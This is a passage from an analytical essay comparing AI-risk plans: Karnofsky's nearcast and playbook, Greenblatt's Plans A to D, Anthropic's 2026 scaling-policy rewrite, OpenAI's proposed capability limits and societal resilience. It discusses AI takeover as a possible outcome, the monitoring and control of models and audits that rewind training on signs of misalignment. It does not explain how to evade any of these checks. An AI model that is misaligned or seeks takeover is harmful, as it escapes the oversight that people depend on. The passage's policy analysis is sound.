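The criticism applies to some plans more than others. Karnofsky's later *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* (2023) has four parts: alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful and careful companies, and information security. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote *The Checklist* (2024) from his company's point of view. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, listed measures to take if powerful AI comes soon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, identifies four kinds of risk, including structural ones, but concentrates on technical measures. The most recent plan in the table is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*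 (2026), a story that recommends a course of action instead of predicting one.

| Plan | One company alone | Several companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's nearcast, 2022 | Alignment, security | Deals, selective sharing | Monitoring, policy groundwork, suppression |
| Karnofsky's playbook, 2023 | Alignment, security, a careful company that succeeds | Standards | Monitoring |
| Bowman, 2024 | Almost everything | Little | The largest decisions, near the end |
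| Hobbhahn, 2025 | Readable AI reasoning, monitoring of models, control, security | Keeping reasoning readable, if rivals gain by dropping it | Little |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Technical measures against misuse and misalignment | Little | Structural risks, which get less attention |
| *AI 2040*, 2026 | Little | Publishing research | US–China agreement, checks on data centres, limits on research |

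Karnofsky's plan doesn't really tilt toward what AI companies can do alone. Magma, his hypothetical AI company, can do only two of his seven tasks by itself, and three need governments to cooperate. Holding politics fixed causes a different problem in his plan, because he gives those three tasks to an agency that everyone already respects. The plans from Bowman, Hobbhahn and the Google DeepMind researchers tilt more toward companies. But Bowman and the DeepMind researchers worked for the companies that would carry out their plans, and people tend to write about what they can do. Six plans are too few to tell whether the tilt came from holding politics fixed or from the writers' employers.

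A plan that relies on one company may also make it hard to see how many things have to go right. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that Google's plan needs and argues that the plan would fail if any one of them did. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. A ninth condition, that no government interferes, would lower this to 39% if it also had a 90% chance. *AI 2040* has the same weakness. Hobbhahn's first reaction to it was that too many improbable things had to go right, although he then decided that this reflected how hard the problem is.

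### Plans A to D

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Greenblatt plans for different political conditions without forecasting which will occur. He sorts possible futures by political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to give up for safety, and asks what people should do at each level.

| Plan | Who is willing to pay for caution | Time for safety work | What to do with it |
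|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several governments, by agreement | About ten years | Slow down together and check that others do |
| B | The US government, for national security | One to three years | Protect the American lead and spend part of it on safety |
| C | The leading company | Months | Spend the company's own lead on safety |
| D | A few people inside the leading company | Almost none | Use a small budget on the cheapest effective measures |

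The AI Futures Project uses similar labels. Mowshowitz writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the group's Plan B includes sabotaging other countries' projects to gain time. The group adds a Plan S, in which governments shut down the development of more powerful AI. The group has some sympathy for this plan but thinks it would be unstable and hard to sell.

Karnofsky's nearcast is roughly Plan C with a longer lead and a respected agency. Its leading company, Magma, is 6 to 24 months ahead, while Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap for Plan C assumes a responsible company 1 to 12 months ahead. They advise the company to keep going until its AI is capable enough to take over safety research, then pause and spend most of the lead making sure the AI is trustworthy. They recommend pausing late because stronger AI does more safety work per month. Some of the lead has to be left over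 because the AIs will also need time once they take over the research.

Advice on timing depends on the political situation. If China's progress comes mostly from stolen American models, an American company that slows down early loses almost none of its lead, because China slows too. Under Plan D, the safety team can't stop the company and may have to do its most important work later, with more dangerous models. Under Plan A, the pause could last until alignment is solved.

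As a desperate option under Plan C, the leading company could stop improving its models, let rivals overtake it, and put all its resources into safety research that it gives away. This very large sacrifice would send governments a signal. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that any chief executive would agree to it. They aren't optimistic about Plan C in general, since they think an AI takeover is arguably its most likely result.

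For that reason they want a company on Plan C to use some of its AI labour to move the world to Plan A or B. The AI could design equipment for checking compliance with an international agreement, or produce demonstrations of danger that officials can understand. Political will is then endogenous, in the terms of the first section. A planner who treats the plan as fixed will undervalue such work.

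Plan A may come too late even if politicians like it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of something like it at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo estimates a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the plan goes ahead. In their story, American candidates fight the 2028 election over AI and the winner acts in 2029. Yet Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, which implies about an even chance that the winner acts too late to prevent it. This is a good argument for the smaller steps on his list, such as rules for American companies that China could later match.

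The loudest objection to *AI 2040*, according to Mowshowitz, was that superintelligence isn't coming any time soon, so there is no reason to accept the drawbacks of slowing down. Other critics doubted that the plan was politically feasible. Kyle Corbitt couldn't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, and after the American ballots of 2026 it is hard to disagree. Nate Soares doubted that the plan would work as written, but thought that attempting it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to choose a shutdown. Greenblatt defends the plan, arguing that it still does some good when governments carry it out badly, as long as they achieve verification and openness.

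### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in 2026

Companies have also had to adjust to politics. Since 2023 Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of dangerous ability with the safeguards the company should have in place first. Many people read it as a promise to pause alone if the safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026), which separates what the whole industry ought to do from what Anthropic will do by itself, mainly publishing a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. By July the policy had reached version 3.4.

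Karnofsky, who led the revision, denies that a recent loss of hope in regulation prompted it. He says the old policy had design flaws. Protecting models against states within about two years would have required a pause that might last for years. Staff also felt pressure to conclude that a model wasn't dangerous, because concluding otherwise would have had such serious consequences. And being unable to show that a model is safe is far from being able to show that it is dangerous. Anthropic added stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its models would help people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that they would.

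This explanation is consistent, but it depends on politics more than Karnofsky suggests. A promise to pause is a flaw mostly because rivals would carry on and governments wouldn't respond. Karnofsky says that slowing down might be right if the rest of the industry were sure to do the same, and that strong political will to treat AI like nuclear power might change the picture. So Karnofsky, the nearcast's main author, stopped supporting fixed commitments to pause in a world where rivals were close and governments reluctant. He says he never wanted companies to pause alone, and the 2023 proposal he worked on with METR had an escape clause for this case. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, still objects that the company abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Whatever the reasons, rewriting a promise when it becomes hard to keep makes the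 next promise less credible.

Karnofsky also predicted that no leading company would slow down much on its own because of such a policy. Nine months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the key passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said no incident had caused it.

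In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7% of its length. This is presumably because smaller experiments continue and delaying one training run holds up little other work. The estimate is consistent with Karnofsky's prediction. The delay may still be worthwhile as security work or as an example to others. Amodei paired it with five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) outlines in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They include giving evaluators the same access as employees and setting a speed limit to stop AI from fully automating its own improvement.

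OpenAI proposed limits on the same day. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

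OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested measuring this partly by perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of text. If a model typically gives the right continuation a probability of *p*, its perplexity is 1/*p*, so a model that gives it 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable.

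Both companies were proposing the deals and policy groundwork that Karnofsky had advised, though neither had committed to wait for the other. The proposals may also reflect pressure from employees at the leading companies who had signed an open letter asking for the ability to slow development. Any shared limit will also need to include Chinese developers, and a limit that American companies designed to suit themselves would have little appeal to them.

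### The case for leaving politics out

A company can carry out few of the measures in these plans. Magma can't pass a law, and Greenblatt and Larsen's advice for Plan C is useful because a company can follow it without one. Political forecasts are also poor, as the workshop on government-led projects showed, and a planner who guesses wrong may do worse than one who ignores politics.

Technical work also seems useful under very different politics. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, brought together people who expect AI to transform the world within a decade and people who expect it to spread slowly, like electricity. Both groups supported alignment research, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Two of these measures need a legislature, so the agreement supports work that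 depends on politics as much as it supports work inside a lab.

Some technical plans also depend on politics. In one plan from Anthropic's alignment researchers, the company audits a model repeatedly during training, rewinds the training if it finds signs of misalignment, and tries again. A company could do this alone, but each rewind takes time, and the number of attempts it can make depends on how close its rivals are and what officials will tolerate.

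The defence therefore works well for the choice of technical research and badly for decisions about when to wait, whom to merge with and what to publish. Seeing this doesn't require much forecasting, because a planner can check whether a recommendation would reverse under plausible political conditions without knowing how likely those conditions are.

### Resilience as the neglected option

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think both sides of this argument leave out the most neglected option. They accept that AI will be transformative and may come to automate AI research, but they expect the pace of its effects to depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations change. They want institutional reform, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. A resilient society can absorb an attack or an accident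 and recover, for example because software makers patch quickly and a power company can run its grid by hand.

Resilience is attractive when politics is uncertain because it helps no matter who builds the dangerous system or whether a government steps in. It also works after somebody publishes a model's weights. Karnofsky's second stage, in which Magma's safe systems find and patch security holes, is a version of it, but he leaves it until after Magma has solved alignment, whereas ordinary defenders could begin now. Forethought makes a related argument that people working today have an advantage on early problems, because later problems will have more people and a great deal of AI labour working on them.

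The main objection to relying on resilience is that an AI could get far ahead of everyone else within months, and hospitals with better-patched software may not matter then. Kokotajlo made roughly this argument to Vitalik Buterin. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan can reply that physical and institutional limits would slow the AI as well. Whether to rely on resilience therefore depends on whether superintelligence would arrive faster than defences could spread. *AI 2040* also sets aside some of the gains from growth for defence, so its supporters disagree with those three mainly about how much resilience can achieve without a slowdown.

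Suppose the planner's invented payoffs also include resilience work, worth 2.5 whether or not politics changes. If the planner knows what politics will do, resilience is never the best choice, because lab-internal work is worth 3 if politics stays frozen and inspectors are worth 4 if it reacts. But if the chance that politics stays frozen is between 50% and 75%, resilience has the highest expected value of the three. A funder who assumes frozen politics will choose lab-internal work and never notice that resilience might be better. This assumption didn't skew Karnofsky's own list, which gives governments plenty to do, but it could easily skew the choices of people who use his scenario to divide a budget.
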